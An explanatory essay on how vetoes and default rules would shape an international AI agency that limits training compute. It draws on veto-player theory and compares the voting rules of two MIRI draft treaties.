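# Vetoes and Default Rules in an International AI Agency

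## Vetoes and defaults in proposals for an AI agency

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which governments would jointly regulate the most capable AI systems. Many proposals model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Under the stronger proposals, the agency would set limits on the training of new AI models, rule on requests for exceptions (for instance, from a medical research project that needs a very large model) and order inspections of data centres to check that developers comply.

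The most commonly proposed limit is a compute ceiling, which caps the number of computing operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer may use to train an AI model. More capable models have generally taken more computation to train, and very large computations need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Inspectors can find and count chips, but a rule about what a model can do would be harder to enforce because nobody knows this for certain before training ends.

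An agency with such powers would probably have to give the United States and China a veto, meaning that either state could block a decision alone. The effect of a veto depends on the default, the rule that applies if the members reach no decision. A veto keeps a restriction in place if that is the default, and otherwise prevents one from being adopted.

### Why the two powers would want a veto

An agreement that lacked either the United States or China would not achieve much. Hopes for any global approach to AI safety depend on cooperation between the two, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Each country can therefore set conditions for joining, and powerful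 states have often asked for a veto or something that works like one.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives several examples of vetoes. It is a rough research note, and its author says much of it comes from conversations with language models, though the voting rules themselves are mostly a matter of public record. The UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no objection from any of its five permanent members. The permanent members insisted on the veto, while the other countries wanted the supermajority and insisted on that. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy, and amendments need 85% of them. Only the United States has more than 15%, so it can block an amendment alone even though the IMF's charter doesn't expressly grant it a veto.

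If an AI agency weighted votes by each country's share of the world's computing power and required an 85% majority, the United States would very likely have a veto. China, which American export controls cut off from the most advanced chips, could not be sure of one, so it would have good reason to ask for rules that give it a veto by name.

States fear what the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whom Forethought cites, call "exploitation costs", the harm a state suffers when others outvote it. They also face "decision costs", the delay and effort of getting more states to agree. A stricter voting rule lowers exploitation costs but raises decision costs. States seem to accept high decision costs where hard power is at stake. In a dataset of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, those concerned with security were more likely than others to require unanimity, which gives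 every member a veto. Both governments treat advanced AI as a matter of security as well as commerce, so they would probably want at least as much protection.

The United States has stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Forethought tentatively attributes this to other members' refusal to accept weighted voting. The evidence is thin, since voting was only one of several American objections to the seabed regime.

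No state has a veto at the IAEA, which is some evidence against the expectation that an AI agency would have them. Its board decides most matters by simple majority and needs a two-thirds majority for the budget and the choice of a director general. But the IAEA's compulsory inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections of civilian sites voluntarily, and the agency does not limit their arsenals. An AI agency would have to restrict American and Chinese developers before anyone else, so the Security Council, where both governments have vetoes, is a better guide to what they would demand.

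Vetoes would also make deadlock more common, so developers would more often be subject to the default rule, which applies when members fail to agree.

### The default and the rule in force

A standing restriction stays in force until the members decide to lift it. An expiring restriction ends on a set date unless they decide to renew it. Tightening a restriction means making it stricter, for example by lowering a compute ceiling, and loosening it means making it less strict.

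The default can differ from the rule now in force. The two are the same when a restriction is standing, but not when it expires. A compute ceiling that runs until 31 December binds developers in November, but the default is no ceiling, because none applies from 1 January unless the members have renewed it. The default can also be stricter than the rule in force. For example, a treaty could set one ceiling for this year and schedule a lower one for next year. One can find the default by supposing that every future meeting ends without agreement and asking what developers may lawfully do once all the dates in the treaty have passed.

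### Two states and one ceiling

Suppose an agency has two members, each with a veto. State A wants a strict limit on training, and State B would prefer no limit. The compute ceiling in force is 10²⁵ FLOP (the numbers are only for illustration), and someone proposes either to tighten it to 10²⁴ or to loosen it to 10²⁶. Under the restrictive default, the ceiling stays in force unless the members change it. Under the permissive default, it expires at the end of December, and the members are holding their last meeting before that date.

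| | Proposal to tighten to 10²⁴ | Proposal to loosen to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrictive default** (the ceiling stands) | B refuses, and the ceiling stays at 10²⁵ | A refuses, and the ceiling stays at 10²⁵ |
| **Permissive default** (the ceiling expires) | B refuses, and there is no ceiling from January | B refuses, and there is no ceiling from January |

Under the restrictive default, either state can block a change to the ceiling. The limit of 10²⁵ stays in place unless A agrees to remove it, so B, which dislikes the limit, has to offer A something in return.

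Under the permissive default, B can refuse whatever A proposes, wait for January and get the outcome it wanted from the start. A has the same veto as before but can do almost nothing with it. If A rejects the ceiling of 10²⁶ because it is too loose, A ends up with no ceiling, which is worse for A. A would do better to accept 10²⁶, or even 10²⁷, if B would agree.

The bottom right cell is the easiest to misread. B has good reason to refuse a ceiling of 10²⁶ because it is stricter than the default, even though it looks like a concession to B because it is looser than the rule in force. "Tighten" and "loosen" describe a change from today's rule, but a veto holder who thinks ahead compares the proposal with what will happen if it fails. Political scientists, who also call the default the reversion point, have built a formal model on this comparison.

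The example is simplified. B might accept a ceiling in exchange for something outside the agency, such as access to chips or lower tariffs, and few governments want no limit at all or the strictest one possible. These factors change how much each side has to concede, but the state that prefers the default still has an advantage.

### One agency, many defaults

An agency would make many kinds of decisions besides setting the ceiling, and existing organisations vary their voting rules by type of decision. Forethought notes that the World Trade Organization requires two thirds of its members to approve a new member and three quarters to waive an obligation. The Seabed Authority's council decides procedural questions by majority but needs unanimity to distribute benefits from mining.

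Defaults can vary in the same way, and a treaty's drafters would have to choose one for each power they give the agency. If a developer asks for an exception to train a model above the ceiling, the treaty could deny the request unless the members approve it, or grant it unless they object within 60 days. With two veto holders, either could block the project under the first rule. Under the second, if an objection needs the support of both, either could let the project proceed by refusing to object. An inspection could likewise require an order from the members, or go ahead on the inspectors' authority unless the members call it off. If the members don't agree on a new budget, last year's funding could continue or stop.

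These choices interact. If a compute ceiling stays in force by default but each inspection needs a vote, a veto holder can block the inspections that would show whether its own companies comply. An agency could also grant exceptions so freely that even a strict ceiling would hardly constrain anyone.

A voting rule can change whose consent is needed once a decision has been delayed long enough. Under the interim agreements of Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, important decisions needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%, which meant at least some European support. After 60 days, by Forethought's account, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could meet without European votes. European members could therefore delay a decision, but they could not block it by themselves if other members supplied the votes.

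### Where governments stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding global limit exists on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), and the United States opposes creating one. President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology, though he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). IANS quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has the Turkish for "globalist regulation", which would mean he was referring specifically to international rules. On either reading, he was rejecting measures such as an agency with a compute ceiling, and he added that "we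 won't allow that to happen". His stated reason, as ABC News reported in September, is that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

China is more open to international oversight of AI, though its position is less specific than it first sounds. It does not oppose such oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July, President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of this commits China to limiting its own developers. A UN framework would also suit China because it already has a veto in the Security Council and would keep it if an AI agency answered to that body.

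At a summit in Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). More seriously, nobody had explained what sort of incident would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China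 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on the subject. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne describes one, so it is safer not to rely on that report. The commitment Bessent described concerns the military use of AI and does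 not limit training.

Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said in an Associated Press story that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and that it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

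The global default for frontier AI is already permissive. The United States can preserve it without a seat in any agency, because declining to sign a treaty has the same effect as a veto. A government that wanted a global limit would need American consent to create one. The default written into the treaty would determine whether it needed that consent again a few years later to keep the limit in force.

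## How the default decides what a veto protects

Political scientists model a veto holder's choice between a proposal and the default by placing every possible rule on a line from strict to loose. Each veto holder has an ideal point, the rule it would choose if it could decide alone, and it likes other rules less the further they are from that point. It accepts a proposal that is at least as close to its ideal point as the default is.

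### School budgets and veto players

The analysis of the default began with local spending in the United States. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who draws up a budget and puts it to a referendum. Voters can accept or reject the budget, but nobody can offer them a different one. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance, which might be zero or last year's amount. Romer and Rosenthal called this level the fall-back position.

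They assumed that the official wants the largest budget that voters will pass. For example, a voter might ideally spend $10 million and dislike overspending as much as underspending. If the fall-back is $8 million, this voter will accept any budget up to $12 million. If the fall-back is zero, the voter will accept up to $20 million to keep the schools from getting nothing. The official can ask for more when the fall-back is worse for voters. Most voters may therefore be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the officials then have less to threaten them with.

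Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, the default budget for its school districts was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" gave districts at least the previous year's spending if voters rejected the new budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the default. The case is useful because the default changed while voters kept their power to refuse, though school districts are very different from superpowers.

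The political scientist George Tsebelis asks how easily a government can change its policies when several actors can block the change. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) calls these actors veto players, meaning people or bodies that must agree to a policy decision. They can include a president, a legislative chamber or a party in a coalition. The United States and China would be veto players in an AI agency that gave each of them a veto. Tsebelis mostly writes about changing the "status quo", but he notes that "default solution" is the more general term because the two can differ, as they do when a compute ceiling expires.

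### One ceiling under three defaults

Suppose again that an agency has two members with vetoes, but both now want some ceiling on training compute. State A would set it at 10²⁷ FLOP and State B at 10²⁵. (Unlike in the earlier example, B is the stricter state. These numbers are also illustrative.) Distances between ceilings are in powers of ten, so 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ are equally far from B's ideal.

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) gives a formula for what a veto holder will accept. If its ideal point is *p* and the default is *q*, it accepts everything between *q* and 2*p* − *q*, which is as far beyond the ideal point as the default is short of it. For B, *p* is 25. If the default is 24, then 2 × 25 − 24 = 26, so B accepts any ceiling between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

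The table treats having no ceiling as a ceiling of 10²⁹, on the assumption that no developer could carry out a larger training run during that period.

| Default | A accepts | B accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴** | 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| **10²⁶** | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | only 10²⁶ |
| **No ceiling (10²⁹)** | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ | 10²¹ to 10²⁹ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ |

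If the default is 10²⁴, both states find it too strict. They disagree about how far to loosen it, but any ceiling between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ would suit both better.

If the default is no ceiling, both states consider the default too loose. B would accept almost any ceiling. A would accept one as low as one-hundredth of the ceiling it wants, because having no ceiling would be at least as bad for it.

If the default ceiling is 10²⁶, A wants to raise it and B wants to lower it. Each vetoes the other's proposals, so the ceiling stays at 10²⁶.

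### The gridlock range

The gridlock range is the set of existing rules that no proposal can replace, because any change makes at least one veto holder worse off. Call the veto holders' ideal points *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. A rule *q* lies in the gridlock range if, for every other rule *x*, at least one veto holder *i* has

|*x* − *p*ᵢ| > |*q* − *p*ᵢ|.

On a line, the gridlock range runs from the veto holders' lowest ideal point to their highest. If *q* lies between these points, loosening it hurts the strictest veto holder and tightening it hurts the laxest. If *q* lies outside the range, a small step towards the range brings every veto holder closer to what they want. For A and B, the range is 10²⁵ to 10²⁷.

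The gridlock range depends only on the ideal points, so it rests on fewer assumptions than the other numbers in the example. A government would accept different limits under a given default if it minded a ceiling that is too loose more than one that is too strict. If "no ceiling" were counted as 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁹, A would refuse any limit below 10²⁶. In both cases, the gridlock range would still run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷.

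The idea comes from research on the US Congress. Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that gridlock is normal in American lawmaking even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. A simple majority often isn't enough to pass a law, because its supporters may also need the votes to override a presidential veto or to end a filibuster, by which a minority of senators can hold up a bill. The legislator who supplies the last vote needed to override a veto is pivotal, and so is the one who supplies the last vote needed to end a filibuster. A policy that lies between these two legislators' positions is hard to change. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the book, the amount of legislation depends on the width of this interval, and moderate policies are the hardest to move. The same would be true of an AI agency, where a ceiling halfway between what Washington and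 Beijing want would be very hard to change, whatever its merits.

A veto therefore entrenches a default only inside the gridlock range. If the default restriction is stricter than both states want, they will loosen it. If both dislike having no rules, they will agree on some rule. Their vetoes affect which rule they choose but don't preserve a default that neither wants.

In the earlier example, the state that disliked the ceiling wanted no limit at all. The gridlock range therefore extended to "no ceiling", the permissive default, so the veto could protect it. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, taken at face value, put the United States in that position today. If American and Chinese officials both came to prefer even a very loose ceiling to none, the absence of a ceiling would fall outside the range.

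Giving a third state a veto widens the range only if that state's ideal lies outside it. If State C's ideal is 10²⁶, nothing changes, since C will accept any ceiling that A and B both accept. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" by the others. But if C's ideal is 10²⁴, the range grows to 10²⁴–10²⁷, and a default of 10²⁴ that A and B would have loosened now stays in place. In his 2002 book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis makes the general point that policies become more stable as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart. An agency with two like-minded veto holders could therefore be more flexible than its voting rule suggests.

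Something like the reverse happened in the European Union, where an informal agreement had given every government a veto in the Council of Ministers, the EU's main lawmaking body at the time. In 1987, the governments adopted qualified majority voting, and within five years they had passed hundreds of new laws to complete the single market. Tsebelis attributes this to the loss of the individual vetoes. But the governments also wanted a single market by then, which must have helped, so the case doesn't separate the effect of the voting rule from that of a change in preferences.

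None of this makes stability good or bad. Tsebelis points out that whether people want the existing rule to be hard to change depends on whether they like it. He finds this trivial but says he has been surprised by how often people ignore it.

### Who writes the proposal

When the default lies outside the gridlock range, both states want to replace it, but they prefer different replacements. If only one state can make proposals and the other can only accept or refuse them, the proposer can choose its favorite of the rules the other would accept. Under a default of 10²⁴, A would propose 10²⁶, the loosest ceiling B would accept. If B were the proposer, it would propose 10²⁵, its ideal, and A would accept.

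Romer and Rosenthal's result about school budgets implies that a stricter default can lead to a looser compute ceiling. Suppose A writes the proposals and the treaty's default is 10²³ instead of 10²⁴. B finds this much too strict and will now accept anything up to 10²⁷ to escape it, so A gets exactly the ceiling it wanted. B would do best with a default of 10²⁵, because A could then offer it nothing better.

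The same thing happens when B writes the proposals. If having no ceiling is as bad for A as a ceiling of 10²⁸, B can get A to accept 10²⁶. If it is as bad as 10²⁹, B can get 10²⁵. A loose default can therefore help the stricter state, provided that the laxer state also wants to avoid it.

So the strictest possible default may not serve drafters who want strict limits. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about sunset laws, which end a government programme on a set date unless legislators renew it. A 1976 bill in Congress would have required new authorisation for federal programmes at least every five years, to eliminate unnecessary ones. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that this might instead increase the power of agencies whose programmes most legislators wanted to keep, since the agencies could threaten those legislators with a budget of zero. They presented this as speculation beyond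 their formal model, and it depends on the agencies controlling what legislators vote on.

In an AI agency, both states might be able to make proposals, in which case the model gives a range of outcomes instead of a single number. Starting from a default of 10²⁴, the two states would probably settle somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, since both would want to loosen any ceiling below 10²⁵ and B would refuse any ceiling above 10²⁶. The exact level would depend on their skill and patience as negotiators. If the new ceiling had no end date, it would become the default, and neither state could move it without the other's consent.

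### When new evidence arrives

Governments will learn more about AI after they sign a treaty, and some of what they learn will change the rule they want. Suppose a standing ceiling of 10²⁶ is in force, with A's ideal at 10²⁷ and B's at 10²⁵, as before. Researchers then find that large models are more dangerous than people had thought. B now wants a ceiling of 10²⁴, but A isn't persuaded and refuses any tightening. Tsebelis's 1995 article includes a diagram of a similar case, in which one of three veto players changes its mind and policy stays the same.

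If the evidence also persuades A, and A's ideal falls to 10²⁵, both states will accept any ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, so they can now tighten the existing one.

Suppose instead that the evidence is reassuring. A wants to loosen the ceiling to 10²⁸, but B still prefers 10²⁵ and refuses. If B's ideal also rises, to 10²⁷, both will accept any ceiling from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, so they can loosen it.

These cases are symmetric because the vetoes obstruct tightening and loosening equally when the standing ceiling is inside the gridlock range. Changing the ceiling requires persuading the state whose ideal point lies on the opposite side of it from the proposed change. If the alarming evidence had moved only A's ideal point, from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵, that would have been enough to tighten the ceiling, because B already wanted a stricter rule.

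The symmetry depends on the default. The next table starts from the same 10²⁶ ceiling and ideal points, and evidence then moves only one state's ideal point. The table compares a ceiling that stays in place, one that expires, and one that drops to 10²³ on a date set in the treaty unless both states agree otherwise.

| If the states do not agree | Reassuring evidence moves A from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | Alarming evidence moves B from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ |
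|---|---|---|
| **The ceiling stays at 10²⁶** | B blocks any loosening | A blocks any tightening |
| **The ceiling expires (10²⁹)** | A refuses any new ceiling below 10²⁷ | Both would still accept 10²⁶ |
| **The ceiling drops to 10²³** | Both would still accept 10²⁶ | B refuses any new ceiling above 10²⁵ |

When the ceiling expires by default, A can loosen it just by changing its mind, because B has to accept a ceiling of at least 10²⁷ or end up with none. B can't tighten the ceiling the same way, because it can't credibly threaten to let the ceiling lapse when it dislikes that outcome more than A does. If the default is a scheduled drop instead, their positions reverse, and B can insist on a tighter ceiling by refusing to extend the old one.

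Both states have the same veto in every row of the table, but the default determines which state can use it to get a new rule and which can only use it to stop one.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model assumes that each state knows what the other will accept. A proposer would then never make an offer that was sure to fail, so nobody would ever cast a veto. Cameron and McCarty conclude from this that a veto its holder rarely uses may still have a large influence, because proposers adjust their offers to avoid it. They explain the vetoes that do happen by arguing that proposers sometimes misjudge the other side.

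Their method for working out when a proposer will take that risk also applies to the compute ceiling. Suppose the default is 10²⁴ and A writes the proposal without knowing whether B's ideal is 10²⁵ or about 3 × 10²⁵, which is half a step looser. Both versions of B would accept 10²⁶, but only the looser one would accept 10²⁷, A's ideal. Offering 10²⁶ leaves A one step from its ideal. Offering 10²⁷ gives A its ideal if B accepts, but leaves A three steps away if B refuses and the ceiling stays at 10²⁴. A will therefore take the risk if it thinks the chance of facing the stricter B is less than one in three.

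If A guesses wrong, a ceiling that both states consider too strict stays in force. The same mistake under a permissive default could leave the world without a ceiling even though both states wanted one. Misjudgement can therefore preserve a default outside the gridlock range, at least until the states try again. Cameron and McCarty also find that vetoes become more likely as the expected distance between the two sides grows, which is a reason to worry about vetoes in an agency run by rivals.

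The simple model also assumes that the states negotiate over only one issue. If they negotiate over the ceiling and inspections together, B might agree to loosen the ceiling in return for more frequent inspections. Tsebelis's test for a treaty with several issues is whether some package would make at least one veto player better off without making another worse off. If there are two states and two issues, and both states measure distance in the same way, the packages that can't be improved on by this test lie on the straight line between the states' ideal points. Most defaults lie off that line, so adding an issue often makes a deal possible. Cameron and McCarty still expect most of the simple model's predictions to hold with several issues, provided each side behaves as a single actor, which is doubtful for the US government.

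Concessions outside the agency can also break a deadlock, but only if the side that wants the change values it more than the other side minds it. Moving the ceiling from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ brings A one step closer to its ideal and takes B one step further away. If a step is worth the same to both, A can't compensate B and still come out ahead. But A could easily value the change more than B minds it if, say, A had several companies waiting to train larger models and B had none.

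The model also treats each decision as the last one and assumes that no state leaves the treaty. In practice, a state might refuse a ceiling that it likes today because it expects the other state to veto any later change. A state that can withdraw will compare each proposal with what it could get outside the treaty. A fixed ceiling such as 10²⁶ can also come to permit more capable models, because better training methods let developers achieve more with the same amount of computation. Both states might then want a lower ceiling, even if neither had become more cautious about AI.

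## What draft AI agreements do when the veto holders disagree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has published two draft treaties that would ban large training runs worldwide. Its researchers want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) because they expect it to cause human extinction if it is built before people know how to control it. The drafts set the same compute ceiling but have very different voting rules, so comparing them shows what a veto for the United States and China would change.

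The older draft is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This book draft would create an agency whose 15-member council decides most questions by majority. The newer draft comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that MIRI first posted in November 2025 and has since revised. In this coalition draft, the council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and both must agree.

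MIRI presents both texts as illustrations and their numbers as best guesses. It admits in the book draft that its staff are not well versed in international law, so some of the gaps described below are probably oversights. But both texts are specific enough to work out what happens when the members fail to decide.

### Fifteen votes or two

In the book draft, five of the 15 seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten members are elected. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. If all 15 vote, eight votes carry a decision, so the elected members could outvote the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France together. MIRI modelled the procedure on the IAEA's board, which also has no vetoes.

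The coalition draft requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, a word it does not define. Unusually, it also sets a default rule that a proposed change is not adopted if the members cannot agree. Each member can separately veto decisions by the agency's technical body. Scher and colleagues argue that the two-member council reflects geopolitical realities and that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few parties have to approve a change. Changes are easier to approve with two members than with a larger council that also needs consensus, but a council of 15 that votes by majority could be more flexible than a council of two rivals.

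The table shows what each draft requires for the main decisions and what happens if that requirement isn't met. A challenge inspection is a visit to a site where inspectors suspect a violation.

| Decision | Book draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Exception to the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Two thirds of the council, or the ban applies | Approval that either power can veto, or the ban applies |
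| **Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP** | Goes ahead after 30 days' silence | Approval that either power can veto, or no run |
| **Lasting change to a threshold** | A majority, or the old threshold stays | Both powers, or the old threshold stays |
| **Emergency change to a threshold** | A majority within 30 days, or it lapses | Both powers within 30 days, or it lapses |
| **Challenge inspection** | A majority, or no inspection | Both powers, or no inspection |
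| **Moving AI chips** | Goes ahead if the agency had a chance to observe | Approval that either power can veto, or no transfer |
| **Amendment to the treaty** | No state objects, or the text stays | Substantial support from the parties, or the text stays |

### The ban on large training runs

Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Both have unlimited duration, so the ban stays in force without renewal, though a state can withdraw with 12 months' notice.

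Under the coalition draft, either power can keep the ban in force by refusing to end it, which is known as a reverse veto. Either power can also block an exception for a particular project by vetoing the technical body's decision to grant it.

The veto protects the ban only while at least one of the two governments wants it. MIRI deliberately set the ceiling below the training compute of models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. If the governments held views close to their present ones, both would probably find this ceiling far too strict. It would then lie outside the gridlock range, and they could agree to raise it as soon as the treaty came into force. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

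The book draft requires fewer council votes to loosen the ban for everyone than to grant one exception. An exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, needs two thirds of the council, which is ten votes, so six members can block it. The agency's Director-General must also consider the activity safe. But the council can change the threshold itself by simple majority, which is eight votes if everyone votes, on a proposal from the Director-General's staff. Eight members could therefore let every developer in the world train a model at 10²⁵ FLOP, while letting a single hospital consortium do so would take ten. MIRI could easily fix this by requiring two thirds for any loosening of the threshold.

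The council can only accept or reject ceilings that the Director-General proposes, much as voters could only accept or reject the school budgets that Romer and Rosenthal studied. If any member could propose a ceiling, the only stable one would be the one preferred by the median member, the eighth of the 15 in order of strictness. Because the Director-General controls the proposals, any ceiling between that member's preference and the Director-General's is hard to change. A majority would reject a move toward the Director-General's preference, and the Director-General would not propose a move toward the median member's. The council needs ten votes to recall the Director-General.

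### Medium-sized runs and chip transfers

Developers could train models with less than 10²² FLOP freely under both drafts. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the drafts have opposite defaults.

Under the book draft, a government reports a planned training run to the agency and provides the code and supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. This is a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. MIRI describes it as requiring "reporting but not approval".

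However, the agency can extend the 30 days repeatedly by giving notice that it needs more time. A government can appeal to the Director-General or the council against excessive delay, but the developer has to wait until the appeal succeeds. The permissive default therefore gives developers little protection against deliberate stalling, though it does protect them if the agency forgets to answer. The agency can also order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The developer can then resume the run only once the agency considers it safe, not merely because the agency hasn't responded.

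In the version of their paper presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues require coalition authorities to approve every run in this range before it begins, and to monitor it. Since the United States and China can each veto decisions by the technical body, a university in either country would in effect need the other country's consent to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. In the book draft, a disagreement on the council wouldn't by itself delay such a project.

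The rules on moving AI chips differ in the same way. Both drafts require 14 days' notice of a transfer, even within a single country. The book draft allows the transfer as long as the agency had an opportunity to observe it, whereas the coalition draft requires the technical body's approval first. Read literally, the coalition draft would let Beijing stop an American company from moving chips between two data centres in Texas. The two governments might well leave each other's routine transfers alone, since each could retaliate. But in a dispute over something else, either could hold up many small decisions.

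### Emergency changes

In both drafts, the Director-General can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If it lapses, the ordinary threshold applies again.

Suppose the Director-General lowers the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP after researchers discover a way to train dangerous models with less compute. In the spatial model, a government will vote to keep the lower ceiling only if its ideal is closer to 10²³ than to 10²⁴, which means below about 3 × 10²³. The coalition draft requires both governments to vote to keep it, so the one with the higher ideal decides. In the book draft, the council's median member decides.

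If the proposal is instead to raise the ceiling to 10²⁵, the stricter power decides under the coalition draft, while the same middle member decides under the book draft. Majority voting makes the ceiling about equally easy to tighten and to loosen. Consensus makes both hard, and because of the 30-day limit, an emergency tightening fails unless the government least worried about the new evidence supports it.

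The coalition draft also leaves it unclear whether a council member can veto an emergency change before it expires. Such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", but each member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions. If that veto covers emergency changes, the emergency ceiling might last only a few hours.

The book draft gives council members 24 hours to look for a consensus. If they don't reach one, they decide by a majority of those present and voting. But a valid vote requires ten members to be present, so six members who opposed an emergency ceiling could let it lapse by staying away for a month, even if the other nine all supported it.

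Neither emergency clause stops the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31. A Director-General with the support of six members of the 15-seat council couldn't be recalled, and could keep an emergency ceiling in place against the wishes of the majority. Under the coalition draft, one power could protect the Director-General from recall, but the other could presumably veto each new order.

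### Inspections and accusations

In the book draft, a challenge inspection needs a majority vote of the council. The country to be inspected must then give access within 24 hours, and it can face at most 20 such inspections a year unless a majority changes the limit. The United States and China would each have one of the 15 votes on whether inspectors should visit their own territory.

Both the country being inspected and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the inspection team, so either government could in principle reject every inspector. The book draft partly addresses this by having the agency keep lists of inspectors approved in advance, but it sets no deadline for approving them.

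The coalition draft gives the two-member council of China and the United States the power to approve challenge inspections. Since the council works by consensus, either country can block an inspection on its own territory. If one accuses the other of a violation, the council can order more monitoring or require a country to give up hardware, but only if the accused country agrees.

The same veto can therefore preserve some restrictions in a treaty and block others. A government that wanted to build larger models could not use its veto to lift the ban, because the ban is the default. But it could block an inspection of a suspicious site and let an emergency tightening lapse, because the defaults there are no inspection and no lower ceiling. A government that wanted strict limits could keep the 10²⁴ ceiling for decades, but it could not inspect its rival or lower the ceiling in response to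 new evidence over the rival's veto.

The treaty has other safeguards. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to chips in declared data centres, and both powers could keep using satellites, intelligence services and informants. Scher and colleagues put particular weight on each power's own efforts to verify the other's compliance. The inspection veto would thus matter most for undeclared sites, where inspectors would also have the least other information.

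Both drafts also let a state act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The state may then take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. These are a last resort, normally taken after sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but the state does not need the council's permission.

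Refusing an inspection would not necessarily end the matter. A small country that refused might be attacked, which would give it a reason to accept the inspection. The United States and China, the two countries that can veto inspections, have the least to fear from refusing one, because each would have to risk war with a nuclear-armed rival to attack the other over a suspicion.

### Amendments, appointments and money

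The book draft gives every state a veto over amendments, although no state has a veto on its council. At least a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all must then accept it. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. The recommendation helps only with states that are indifferent, slow or badly organised, because their silence then counts as consent.

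MIRI wants amendments to be difficult so that governments don't relax the thresholds under short-term pressure. Yet the council can change the thresholds, among other details, by majority vote. The amendment rule does protect the voting procedure, so China could lose a vote on the ceiling but still block other countries from changing how the council votes.

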